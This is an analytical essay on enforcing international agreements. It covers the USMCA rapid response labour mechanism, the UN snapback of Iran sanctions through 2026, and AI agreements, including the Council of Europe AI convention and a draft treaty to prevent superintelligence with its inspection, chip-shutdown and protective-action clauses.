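Some members of the US Congress did not think that cases between governments would be enough, even with the presumption. At their insistence, the USMCA gained a rapid response mechanism for individual workplaces. It covers denials of the right to form a union and bargain collectively in manufacturing, services and mining, but not in farming. One version applies between the United States and Mexico and another between Canada and Mexico.

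Most cases start with a petition to a government, usually from a union, and the government decides whether to pursue it. Under the Aarhus Convention, by contrast, a member of the public can complain directly to the treaty's committee. The annex on the mechanism requires a "good faith basis" for believing that a factory is denying workers their rights. This is a much lower standard than the Guatemalan panel's test, but it applies only to starting a case.

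The complainant first asks the other government to investigate. That government has ten days to say whether it will, and 45 days from the request to report and try to fix the problem. Meanwhile, the complainant may hold up the final customs settlement on the factory's goods, which leaves the company unsure what duties it will owe before anyone has ruled against it. If the governments then disagree about the facts or the remedy, the complainant can ask for a panel. The treaty's secretariat draws the three members by lot, one each from an American list, a Mexican list and a jointly agreed list.

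The panel can ask to visit the factory. If the accused government does not answer within seven working days, the panel treats this as a refusal, and it must take a refusal into account in its ruling. The annex does not specify how much weight a refusal carries. The panel should rule within 30 days of a visit, or of its formation if there is no visit.

The penalties fall on the factory's goods and services, not on the country's trade in general:

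- After a first finding against a factory, the complainant may withdraw its low-tariff treatment or impose penalties on what it produces.
- If the factory, or another with the same owner and similar products, already has one finding against it, the penalties can extend to the owner's related goods.
- After at least two earlier findings, the complainant may refuse the goods entry altogether.

The complainant must lift the penalties once the two governments agree that the workers have their rights back. If they disagree, the accused government can return to the panel. A government that believes the other has used the mechanism in bad faith can take that claim to an ordinary USMCA panel. If it wins, it may be able to bar the other from using the mechanism for two years.

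By August 2026 the United States had used the mechanism in about 40 cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many ended during Mexico's first review or with an agreed plan to correct the problem, and only six involved a panel. In *Consequences of Non-Compliance of Labor Provisions*, De La Cruz (2022) concluded from early cases that the agreement did not have the shortcomings of earlier American agreements, and that firms in Mexico faced a substantial risk of losing their tariff benefits.

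Mexico has never brought a case against an American factory, but this is weak evidence about conditions there because the two governments accepted different terms. Mexico can complain only about a workplace already under an enforced order from the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union rights. The United States can complain about any covered Mexican workplace where it suspects a breach of Mexico's reformed labour law. Some members of Congress called these terms "important safeguards".

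Funding also explains part of the difference in use. Congress set aside $30 million over eight years to monitor compliance, which pays for labour attachés in Mexico, and another $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its reforms. The Trump administration later cut the Labor Department's funding for such work and ended projects in Mexico. In 2026, however, the department announced $23 million for labour law enforcement there.

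### The San Martín mine

The first case to end in a panel ruling concerned a lead, zinc and copper mine in the Mexican state of Zacatecas. Workers had gone on strike there in 2007. In May 2023 the AFL-CIO, the United Steelworkers and the Mexican miners' union Los Mineros complained that the owner, Grupo México, had restarted the mine despite the strike and was bargaining with a different group of workers. The US government took up the case a month later. Mexico reviewed it and found no violation, and the United States then asked for a panel.

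The panel ruled in April 2024, and *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*, by a lawyer at the American firm Kelley Drye, explains the reasoning. The mechanism covers only workplaces whose products cross the border or compete with the other country's products. The panel held that the United States had to prove this for the San Martín mine itself. American officials had shown that the mine's owner, a Grupo México subsidiary, sold metal in both countries, but the subsidiary also owned other mines, and no evidence tied the sales to San Martín.

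The company supplied the missing proof when it told the panel in its own submission that other firms in its group, all in Mexico, used everything the mine produced. The panel treated this as an admission that the mine sold metal in Mexico, and found it more likely than not that the metal competed with American products there. Without that submission, the United States would have failed to prove the trade link, as it had seven years earlier in the Solesa plantation case. The labour chapter's presumption applies to cases about a government's failure to enforce its laws. Under the rapid response mechanism, the complainant still has to prove that the workplace is covered.

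The United States still lost, on a different point, because the mechanism applies only to rights under the labour law that Mexico reformed in 2019, and the old strike was still before the labour boards under the earlier law. One panel member wrote separately that the company's bargaining would probably have broken the 2019 law if it had applied. The panel called the facts highly unusual, and the Kelley Drye lawyer thought only two of the other 21 American cases up to then could have failed for the same reason.

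The case took eleven months from petition to ruling, compared with more than nine years for the Guatemala case. But the panel alone took almost eight months, far longer than the 30 days the annex envisages after a visit. Most of the benefit of speed has therefore come from cases the governments settled between themselves.

The future of these rules is uncertain. At the first joint review of the USMCA in July 2026, the United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form" for another 16 years, although Mexico and Canada wanted to. The agreement stays in force until 2036, and the three governments will review it every year unless they agree to extend it. The US government has said it wants better enforcement of labour law in Mexico, and talks continue.

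The United States has also acted outside the USMCA's procedures. The agreement requires each party to ban imports made with forced labour. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found, in an investigation under US law, that Canada and Mexico had failed to enforce such bans effectively, and imposed a 10 percent tariff. The US government both made the accusation and ruled on it. Canada and Mexico dispute the findings and the tariff.

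## 2015 to 2026: sanctions on Iran that return by default

When the United States imposed its forced-labour tariff on Canada and Mexico, it ruled on its own accusation. In July 2015 the UN Security Council, with Iran's agreement, gave several governments a similar power over Iran. Any of them could accuse Iran of breaking a nuclear deal, and UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No judge had to find a breach. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism, known as snapback, in 2025.

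### Getting round the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions that increased pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, including through sanctions. On 14 July 2015 Iran, the European Union, Germany and the five states with a veto on the Council agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The American ambassador told the Council that Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98 percent of its enriched uranium. In return, the sanctions would end.

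But Iran might take the relief and then cheat. Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. Western governments would then have given up sanctions that they could not get back. The negotiators therefore reversed the vote. Under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously that month, members vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text. Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out the steps:

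1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight, Greenwich Mean Time, after the thirtieth day.

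A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needs nine votes and no veto. An accuser with a veto can therefore defeat it alone, even if the other fourteen members support it. Germany has no veto, so to defeat the resolution it would need another state's veto or seven members that do not vote in favour. The WTO's rule on retaliation is similar, but a WTO complainant must first win a ruling.

Under paragraph 11, the accuser only has to believe that Iran has failed to perform its commitments. The Council said it would consider the views of the states involved and of the deal's advisory board, but those views cannot stop the 30-day countdown. The accuser can stop it under paragraph 13 by telling the Council that the two sides have resolved the issue. Sanctions could therefore return even if Iran had a good answer to the accusation, because members do not vote on whether it broke the deal.

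The returning sanctions also apply only to Iran, although paragraph 10 mentions complaints against any participant. If another participant broke its promises, Iran would gain nothing by notifying the Council. It could only stop keeping its own promises, which it began to do in 2019.

Under paragraph 8, the resolution's provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

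### The United States tries after leaving

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October. Six days later the United States notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance.

There was strong evidence of Iran's non-performance. According to *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), by November 2020 Iran held nearly twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The dispute was about standing, specifically whether the United States was still a "JCPOA participant State" after leaving the deal.

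The American ambassador to the UN, Craft (2020), argued in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* that the United States was still a participant with the right to trigger the return of sanctions, even though it had left the deal. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the "JCPOA participants" by name, including the United States. Paragraph 11 adds the word "State", which excludes the European Union, but sets no other condition. The Council could have limited the right to states "currently" taking part but did not. Craft added that the United States had broken no law by abandoning the deal, because it was a political arrangement with no legal force, and that only the Council could change the wording of its resolution.

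Every Security Council member except the United States and the Dominican Republic called the US move to restore sanctions illegal, according to AP's *UN security council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran* (2020). France, Germany and Britain called the US notification "incapable of having legal effect". Indonesia's ambassador, Djani, wrote in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (2020) that the United States could not use the mechanism because it had withdrawn from the nuclear deal.

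The majority had the better argument. Trump's order of May 2018 had a passage headed "Ending United States Participation in the JCPOA", and it is hard to call a state a participant after it has announced the end of its participation, particularly when paragraph 10 encourages participants to settle their disputes through the deal's own procedures. The American reading does fit the words of paragraph 10, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the resolution does not address what happens to the mechanism if a participant stops keeping its commitments. One more sentence in the resolution would have avoided the dispute.

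The outcome depended more on who had to act than on legal argument. Djani was also the Council's president that month. He asked the members for their views and announced that he was "not in the position to take further action". The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but the UN Secretary-General said it was uncertain whether the process had begun and took no action. The sanctions were supposed to return automatically, but someone still had to accept that the notification was valid, and the resolution does not specify who decides this.

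### A finding, then bombs

IAEA inspectors had meanwhile spent years asking about uranium traces they had found at undeclared sites in Iran. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, but Iran denies this. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution, as DW quotes it, cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities at several places. Because the finding was about cooperation, the Board did not have to show that Iran was building a bomb. The Board also relied on the safeguards rule under which the Agency's inability to verify counts against the state.

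The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council that day. According to a UK government statement (2026), the Board has a mandatory duty to report non-compliance but delayed doing so in June and again in September 2025 to give Iran more time. The Board's conduct fits Findlay's view that it has some choice, whatever the Agency's Statute requires.

Iran responded that it would open a new enrichment site. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, according to the IAEA (2025). The strikes damaged the sites but also ended the inspections that could have shown where the uranium was. That loss is worth considering in any agreement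 that allows protective strikes, as one AI draft does.

### September 2025

The European governments had to give notification by mid-September, because otherwise the resolution would expire before the 30 days were over. They offered to agree to an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, dealt with the concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but talks in August failed.

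On 28 August the three countries' envoys to the UN delivered their foreign ministers' notification in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025). The notification contained far more evidence than paragraph 11 required. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. In May 2025 the IAEA had reported 8,413 kilograms, about 28 times the limit. Some 409 kilograms were enriched to up to 60 percent, which the ministers put at more than nine times the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Iran had also restarted enrichment at its Fordow plant and ended the extra monitoring that the deal required.

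On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had put forward as that month's president. The draft needed nine votes and got four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Because the draft fell short of nine votes, the states accusing Iran did not need to veto it.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months. Their ambassadors pointed out that Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September to resume inspections, and Russia's said Iran was meeting the European conditions. France's ambassador replied that Iran still had not met "a minimal demand", to disclose where 450 kilograms of its enriched uranium were. According to Security Council Report (2025), an earlier version of the draft would have stopped the Council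 from acting on Iran during the extension, which would have blocked snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause, but the draft received only four votes.

The 30 days ended on 27 September. Britain's position is that the six old resolutions came back into force on the 28th.

### Both sides' law

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

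The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the notification was unlawful because the Europeans had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had referred Iran's breaches to that procedure in January 2020 and had negotiated for more than five years. The text supports the Europeans, since paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the procedure and paragraph 11 does not make it a condition of notification.

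Iran also argued that the three European countries had lost their standing by breaking the deal themselves. In a letter published by the IAEA, Iran wrote that Russia and China agreed. The complaint had some basis, because after American sanctions returned in 2018, Iran received much less than the deal had promised. China's ambassador said that this had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back" its compliance. But the Europeans had never left the deal. If accusing a participant of non-performance were enough to remove its standing, Iran could defeat any notification with a counter-accusation.

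Britain's ambassador said the process required only a notification of what a participant believes to be significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. This was consistent with Britain's rejection of a similar American case in 2020, because Britain had objected then to who sent the notification, not to how little the sender had to prove.

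Iran's other main argument is that Resolution 2231 has expired. On 2 December 2026 its chargé d'affaires at the UN objected to a new report by the Secretary-General on the resolution. According to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), he wrote that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that nobody had a mandate to report on it. But under paragraph 12 the return of the old sanctions cancels paragraph 8, which contains the expiry date, and paragraph 9 confirms that the resolution then does not expire. The expiry argument therefore adds nothing to the argument about the notification, because the expiry date no longer mattered if the notification was valid, and the sanctions never returned if it was not.

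The resolution names no court to settle the matter. In 2020 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American claim, and nearly every government ignored it. In 2025 most members backed the accusers, but Russia and China did not, and both can veto further Council action.

### Sanctions without a working committee

In 2006 the Council created a committee in Resolution 1737 to oversee the sanctions and report every 90 days. In the Western view, the committee returned when the sanctions did. But it needs a chair and a panel of experts, and Russia and China have refused to help revive it. In March 2026 they blocked the Council's programme of work for the month and opposed the committee's report. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August the dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on the leaders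 of its committees for a record eight months.

The United States then proposed a resolution to extend the UN's monitoring of the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it in September 2026, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The negotiators of 2015 had designed snapback so that the sanctions would return automatically and no veto could stop them, but monitoring the sanctions still depended on ordinary votes, which Russia and China could veto.

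| Date | Body and question | For, against, abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board: find Iran in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | Passed |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council: keep sanctions lifted | 4, 9, 2 | Failed, so sanctions were due to return |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council: extend the arrangement by six months | 4, 9, 2 | Failed |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board: report Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | Passed |
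| 17 September 2026 | Security Council: extend expert monitoring of sanctions | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 October 2026 | Security Council: hold a meeting on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | Passed, because no veto applies to procedure |

Sanctions also depend on governments refusing to trade. In an editorial, the American state broadcaster VOA accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 and of buying Iranian missiles, in breach of the restored resolutions. Russia doesn't accept that those resolutions are in force, so it has no reason to obey them. Without experts, the committee can do little to establish whether the accusations are true.

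### The inspectors are still outside

*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the IAEA's Board passed a resolution in November 2025 urging Iran to give access and account for its uranium, and that Iran responded by cancelling the September agreement on resuming inspections. Attacks on Iran resumed in 2026. Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that Iran's ambassador told the Council that more than 4,000 civilians had died, that 254 children had been killed in a school playground on 28 February, and that attacks had hit nuclear sites under safeguards up to eleven times.

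In June 2026 the Board declared access to Iran's sites and information about its uranium "essential and urgent", the wording it had used against North Korea in 1993. On 9 September, almost fifteen months after its finding, it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

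The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council on 27 October that inspectors had been available to return for many months, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Iran had not given them the access they needed to check its declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at any bombed or undamaged site except the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Russia's ambassador replied that Iran had allowed inspections at undamaged sites and that the American and Israeli strikes had made verification harder. Both statements may be true, since Bushehr is undamaged, but it is a power station, and the Agency is worried about what happened to the enriched uranium.

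### What the threat achieved

In 2015, snapback made it easier for governments that distrusted Iran to give up their sanctions. It is harder to tell how far it then deterred Iran from breaking the agreement. Iran largely kept to the limits from January 2016, when the relief began, until July 2019, when the IAEA began reporting persistent breaches, but it was also gaining from the relief, which gave it another reason to comply.

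American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran gained from the deal, so the threat to remove the rest was weaker. Iran began exceeding the limits step by step in 2019, but the European governments waited six years to use their right to bring back the UN sanctions. One reason was probably that doing so would restore every old sanction at once, whether Iran was 10 percent over its uranium limit or 28 times over. Iran had also warned, in a statement recorded in paragraph 13, that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. Each new breach could therefore look too small to justify ending what remained of it. Smaller penalties that also returned by default might have been easier to use early.

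The mechanism worked as intended as a way around a veto. On the Western reading, the European notification brought back six resolutions in 31 days, against the wishes of two permanent members. The IAEA Board's finding, which rested on inspectors' work and followed the usual route, took almost fifteen months to reach the Council and has led to no new sanctions.

But snapback could only change which sanctions were legally in force. It could not make Russia stop selling weapons, supply the committee with a chair or bring inspectors back to bombed sites. As the deadline approached, the Europeans offered Iran more time if it let the inspectors back in. By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iran, so it had less reason to believe that cooperating would protect it. Thirteen months after the sanctions were due to return, the Agency still could not verify the 440 kilograms of highly enriched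 uranium.

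## 2023 to 2026: AI agreements signed and drafted

The inspectors waiting to return to Iran have an agreement that entitles them to enter, but no government has accepted anything similar for AI. Governments that signed the one binding AI treaty agreed to report on their own conduct and discuss their disagreements. Researchers have drafted much harsher agreements, including one that would let a government destroy another's data centres, but no government has adopted any of them.

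### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges each party to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, protect its democratic institutions and follow general principles such as transparency and accountability. Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, which a government may adjust to the severity and likelihood of harm. Two governments can therefore meet the same duty in very different ways, and it would be hard for an accuser to show that one had fallen short.

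Under Article 3, governments must apply the convention to their own AI systems and to those of companies acting for them. For all other companies, they need only "address risks and impacts". Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. A complainant would have to read the respondent's declaration to find out what the respondent must do, and the respondent may amend that declaration at any time.

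The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A huge training run for an unreleased model would therefore not normally break its rules.

Each party to the convention must report on its measures within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The Conference of the Parties, where all the parties meet, decides the format. The convention has no procedure for handling a missing or evasive report. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, has a committee that can open a case when a government fails to file a required document.

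The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and can help parties reach a "friendly settlement" of a dispute. A party with a grievance cannot call a meeting alone. The Conference meets when the Council's Secretary General considers it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. The only penalty the text mentions is unrelated to AI. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that the Council has expelled for seriously violating its basic principles.

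Under Article 29 of the AI convention, the parties to a dispute "shall seek a settlement" through negotiation or other peaceful means "of their choice". Both sides have to agree on the means, so a respondent that refuses arbitration can keep the dispute in negotiation indefinitely. The convention does not require a complainant to show harm, and an unharmed party could probably argue that the duties are owed to all parties, as The Gambia did against Myanmar. But unlike the Genocide Convention, the AI convention names no court, so nobody would have the power to rule on that argument.

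Members of the public have no right to complain to the Conference. They may get some help at home from the independent body that Article 26 requires each party to have, with the powers and money to oversee compliance. In the Council's member states, a person whose rights an AI system has violated can also go to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The parties could add stronger enforcement procedures later, but it would be difficult. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government could block the creation of a compliance committee. The parties to the Aarhus Convention created their committee by a decision in 2002 because their treaty instructed them to set up a review of compliance, an instruction the AI convention lacks. Governments that want a complaints procedure might do better to write a separate protocol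 for those willing to join it. The preamble allows for this by describing the convention as a framework that other instruments may supplement.

### Why it is not yet in force

Critics have focused on how much the convention leaves out. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) credits it with flexible, technology-neutral principles but expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. The private sector is not entirely exempt, since every party must do something about the risks from companies. But this requirement adds little in practice, because each government defines the duty for itself and could hardly be found in breach of it.

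The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this kind of treaty "expressive hard law", according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It has the form of binding law, but so far it has mainly let governments announce their support for regulating AI. Under the general law of treaties, however, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose even before it ratifies.

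By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe states. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a state, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. Three of the fifteen Council of Europe states that have signed must therefore ratify, along with one more signatory. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and its first reports could arrive as late as 2029.

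Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament, legal checks and new national rules. Governments may also be wary of the Conference, which would interpret the convention and gradually form common expectations. The first reason is more plausible because the Conference can do little to a government that ignores it.

Other recent agreements between governments offer even less basis for enforcement. The dialogue on superintelligence that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to in September 2026 is voluntary. In November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but *The Science Diplomat* reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

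### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, has argued for many years that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. In November 2025 four members of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full treaty text with commentary on each article. The treaty is unusually specific about enforcement, so a reader can follow an accusation through it clause by clause.

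The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would check compliance. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it. Other states could join the treaty, and the Council could add members.

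A complainant would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could prove of a half-trained model in a locked building. Under Article II, development that exceeds the treaty's limits without the Technical Body's permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Unlike the presumption of harm in trade law, this one comes with no mention of the accused member's right to rebut it.

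That assumption covers many ordinary projects. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴. They set the limit low to leave a margin, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. A firm that wanted to train a medical model above the limit could ask the Technical Body for an exception. But if it went ahead without asking, or miscounted, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build something able to destroy humanity. That presumption is much more reasonable for a hidden run than for a miscounted one.

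### Chips that must be switched off

The draft puts the burden of proof on the operator for computing equipment that governments declare. Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments must list these clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so nobody can hide chips by reporting them as broken.

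A developer planning a medium-sized run must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The Technical Body may refuse permission if the inspectors don't get enough access. The rule applies to every party, so a French or Brazilian company would need the consent of both the United States and China.

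Article VII has the most demanding rule. Inspectors continuously monitor declared chips through methods such as cameras, power readings and rerunning some declared computations to see whether the results match. If the Technical Body concludes that its methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

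Under nuclear safeguards, doubt also counts against the inspected state, but the IAEA's Board has to vote, and the Security Council may then do nothing. Under Article VII, doubt alone triggers the consequence. No state has to accuse another, and nobody has to show that a forbidden run took place.

This could be hard on honest operators, because the doubt may come from poor measuring tools rather than anything they did. The drafters acknowledge that methods of verifying AI are at an early stage. They expect that until better tools exist, inspectors would have to be on site permanently or the chips would have to stay off. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that can monitor themselves reliably enough to resist a capable government. Many data centres might therefore be shut down in the treaty's early years. Still, a mistaken shutdown costs money and can be reversed, which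 makes it a reasonable response to weak evidence.

The drafters allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. They accept that other countries might find this unfair.

Article III also gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, with no exception for decisions about a member's own chips. The United States and China could apparently each veto a finding that one of their own data centres had to shut down. The draft does not distinguish decisions from technical assessments, though a lawyer might argue that Article VII depends only on an assessment. If the veto applies, the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI computing power, could exempt themselves from the treaty's strictest rule while every other country remained bound by it.

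### Who may accuse

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another's compliance without showing that it has suffered harm. It notifies the accused government, the head of the Technical Body and the Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but ten thousand H100 chips running at half speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, before the explanation is due.

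If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to rule. After finding a violation, the Council may require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other parties take "protective actions". Article XI does not set a standard of proof or specify what the Council should conclude if the accused state stays silent.

A case could also begin without a complaint by a state. A division of the Technical Body would collect information from governments, and the Council could act on its analysis. Individuals, such as the engineer who talked to a journalist in the hypothetical case, could report concealed chips or forbidden runs to inspectors through confidential channels, anonymously if they prefer. The draft voids agreements that forbid such reports, requires governments to offer whistleblowers asylum, and treats retaliation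 against them as a breach of the treaty.

These protections are in tension with Article IX, which lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The researcher's own government may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct", and few researchers would describe a secret state project in front of their own officials.

Each party also promises not to interfere with the others' satellites and similar means of observation, and not to use deliberate concealment to block verification. A complainant can prove a breach of these promises more easily than a training run. Photographs of a government disguising a cooling plant might establish a breach, regardless of what the chips inside were doing.

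### An inspection the accused can refuse

Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The drafters write that they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote its clause giving every party the right to request one. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless its council stops it, but the draft requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and neither Article III nor Article X excludes an accused member from that decision.

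The United States could therefore stop an inspection of an American site by withholding its consent, and China could stop one in China. Either could also block an inspection of a friendly state that is not on the Council. Any new Council member would gain the same power. If a complainant asked the Council to rule on the breach itself, any member could block the ruling too, because all of the Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus.

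Another version of the same institute's text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. This draft would create an assembly of all the parties and a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council but no vetoes, and the assembly would elect the other ten members. A majority could order an inspection.

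| Text | What an inspection needs | Can an accused council member stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Fewer than 31 of 41 members voting to stop it | No, because it does not take part |
| Draft on the book's website | 8 of 15 members in favour | No, because it has one vote |
| Institute's draft of November 2025 | Every member in favour, at first the United States and China | Yes |

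Even the website version uses an approval vote, unlike the chemical convention.

The drafters defend the two-member council as realistic. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes, and that powerful states will join only if the treaty fits their security interests. They are probably right about Washington and Beijing, neither of which would readily let eight other governments open a military data centre to inspection. But a rule against voting in one's own case would work only on a larger council, because excluding the accused from a council of two would leave the accuser to decide alone.

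If an inspection is approved, the accused state must grant access within 24 hours, much sooner than under the chemical convention. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. But the inspectors, who come from lists that the Technical Body maintains, need the accused state's approval, and the draft has no provision for a government that objects to all of them. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

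The drafters expect the two powers to rely mostly on their own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body must also pass everything it learns to both of them unfiltered, though not to the other parties. Each power would then decide for itself whether a violation had occurred, as Washington and Moscow did about the 9M729 missile. That dispute ended the INF Treaty, but under the institute's draft, a party convinced of a violation could instead use force to stop it.

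### Protective actions

Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or intends to do so imminently. These actions include cyber-attacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons as soon as security allows, state what would make it stop, and stop when the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

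The government that wants to act decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, without a council's prior agreement. "Credible evidence" is a higher standard than the belief that was enough for snapback, but a mistaken bombing is much harder to undo than a mistaken return of sanctions.

An attacker also has to show less than the wording suggests. Under the presumption in Article II, it needs only credible evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit, not proof that the target was trying to build superintelligence. That limit is lower than the computation used to train models that anyone could download in 2025.

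The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. This might restrain a smaller state, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself because the Council decides by consensus. The listed responses, such as giving up hardware, are meant for states that break the AI limits, and they do not include compensation for a country that turns out to be innocent.

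Article XII is also legally difficult because the draft bases it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A party might be able to consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, but Article XII also covers countries that never joined and so have not consented.

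The drafters reply that states will use force against a threat to their survival regardless of any treaty, so it is better to write down the conditions. They argue that an explicit threat deters better and that the text can limit abuse. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. Their point about clarity has some merit, because a government that must publish its target and its reasons is easier to hold to them. But Article XII also makes using force less risky, since every other party has promised in advance not to treat it as a provocation.

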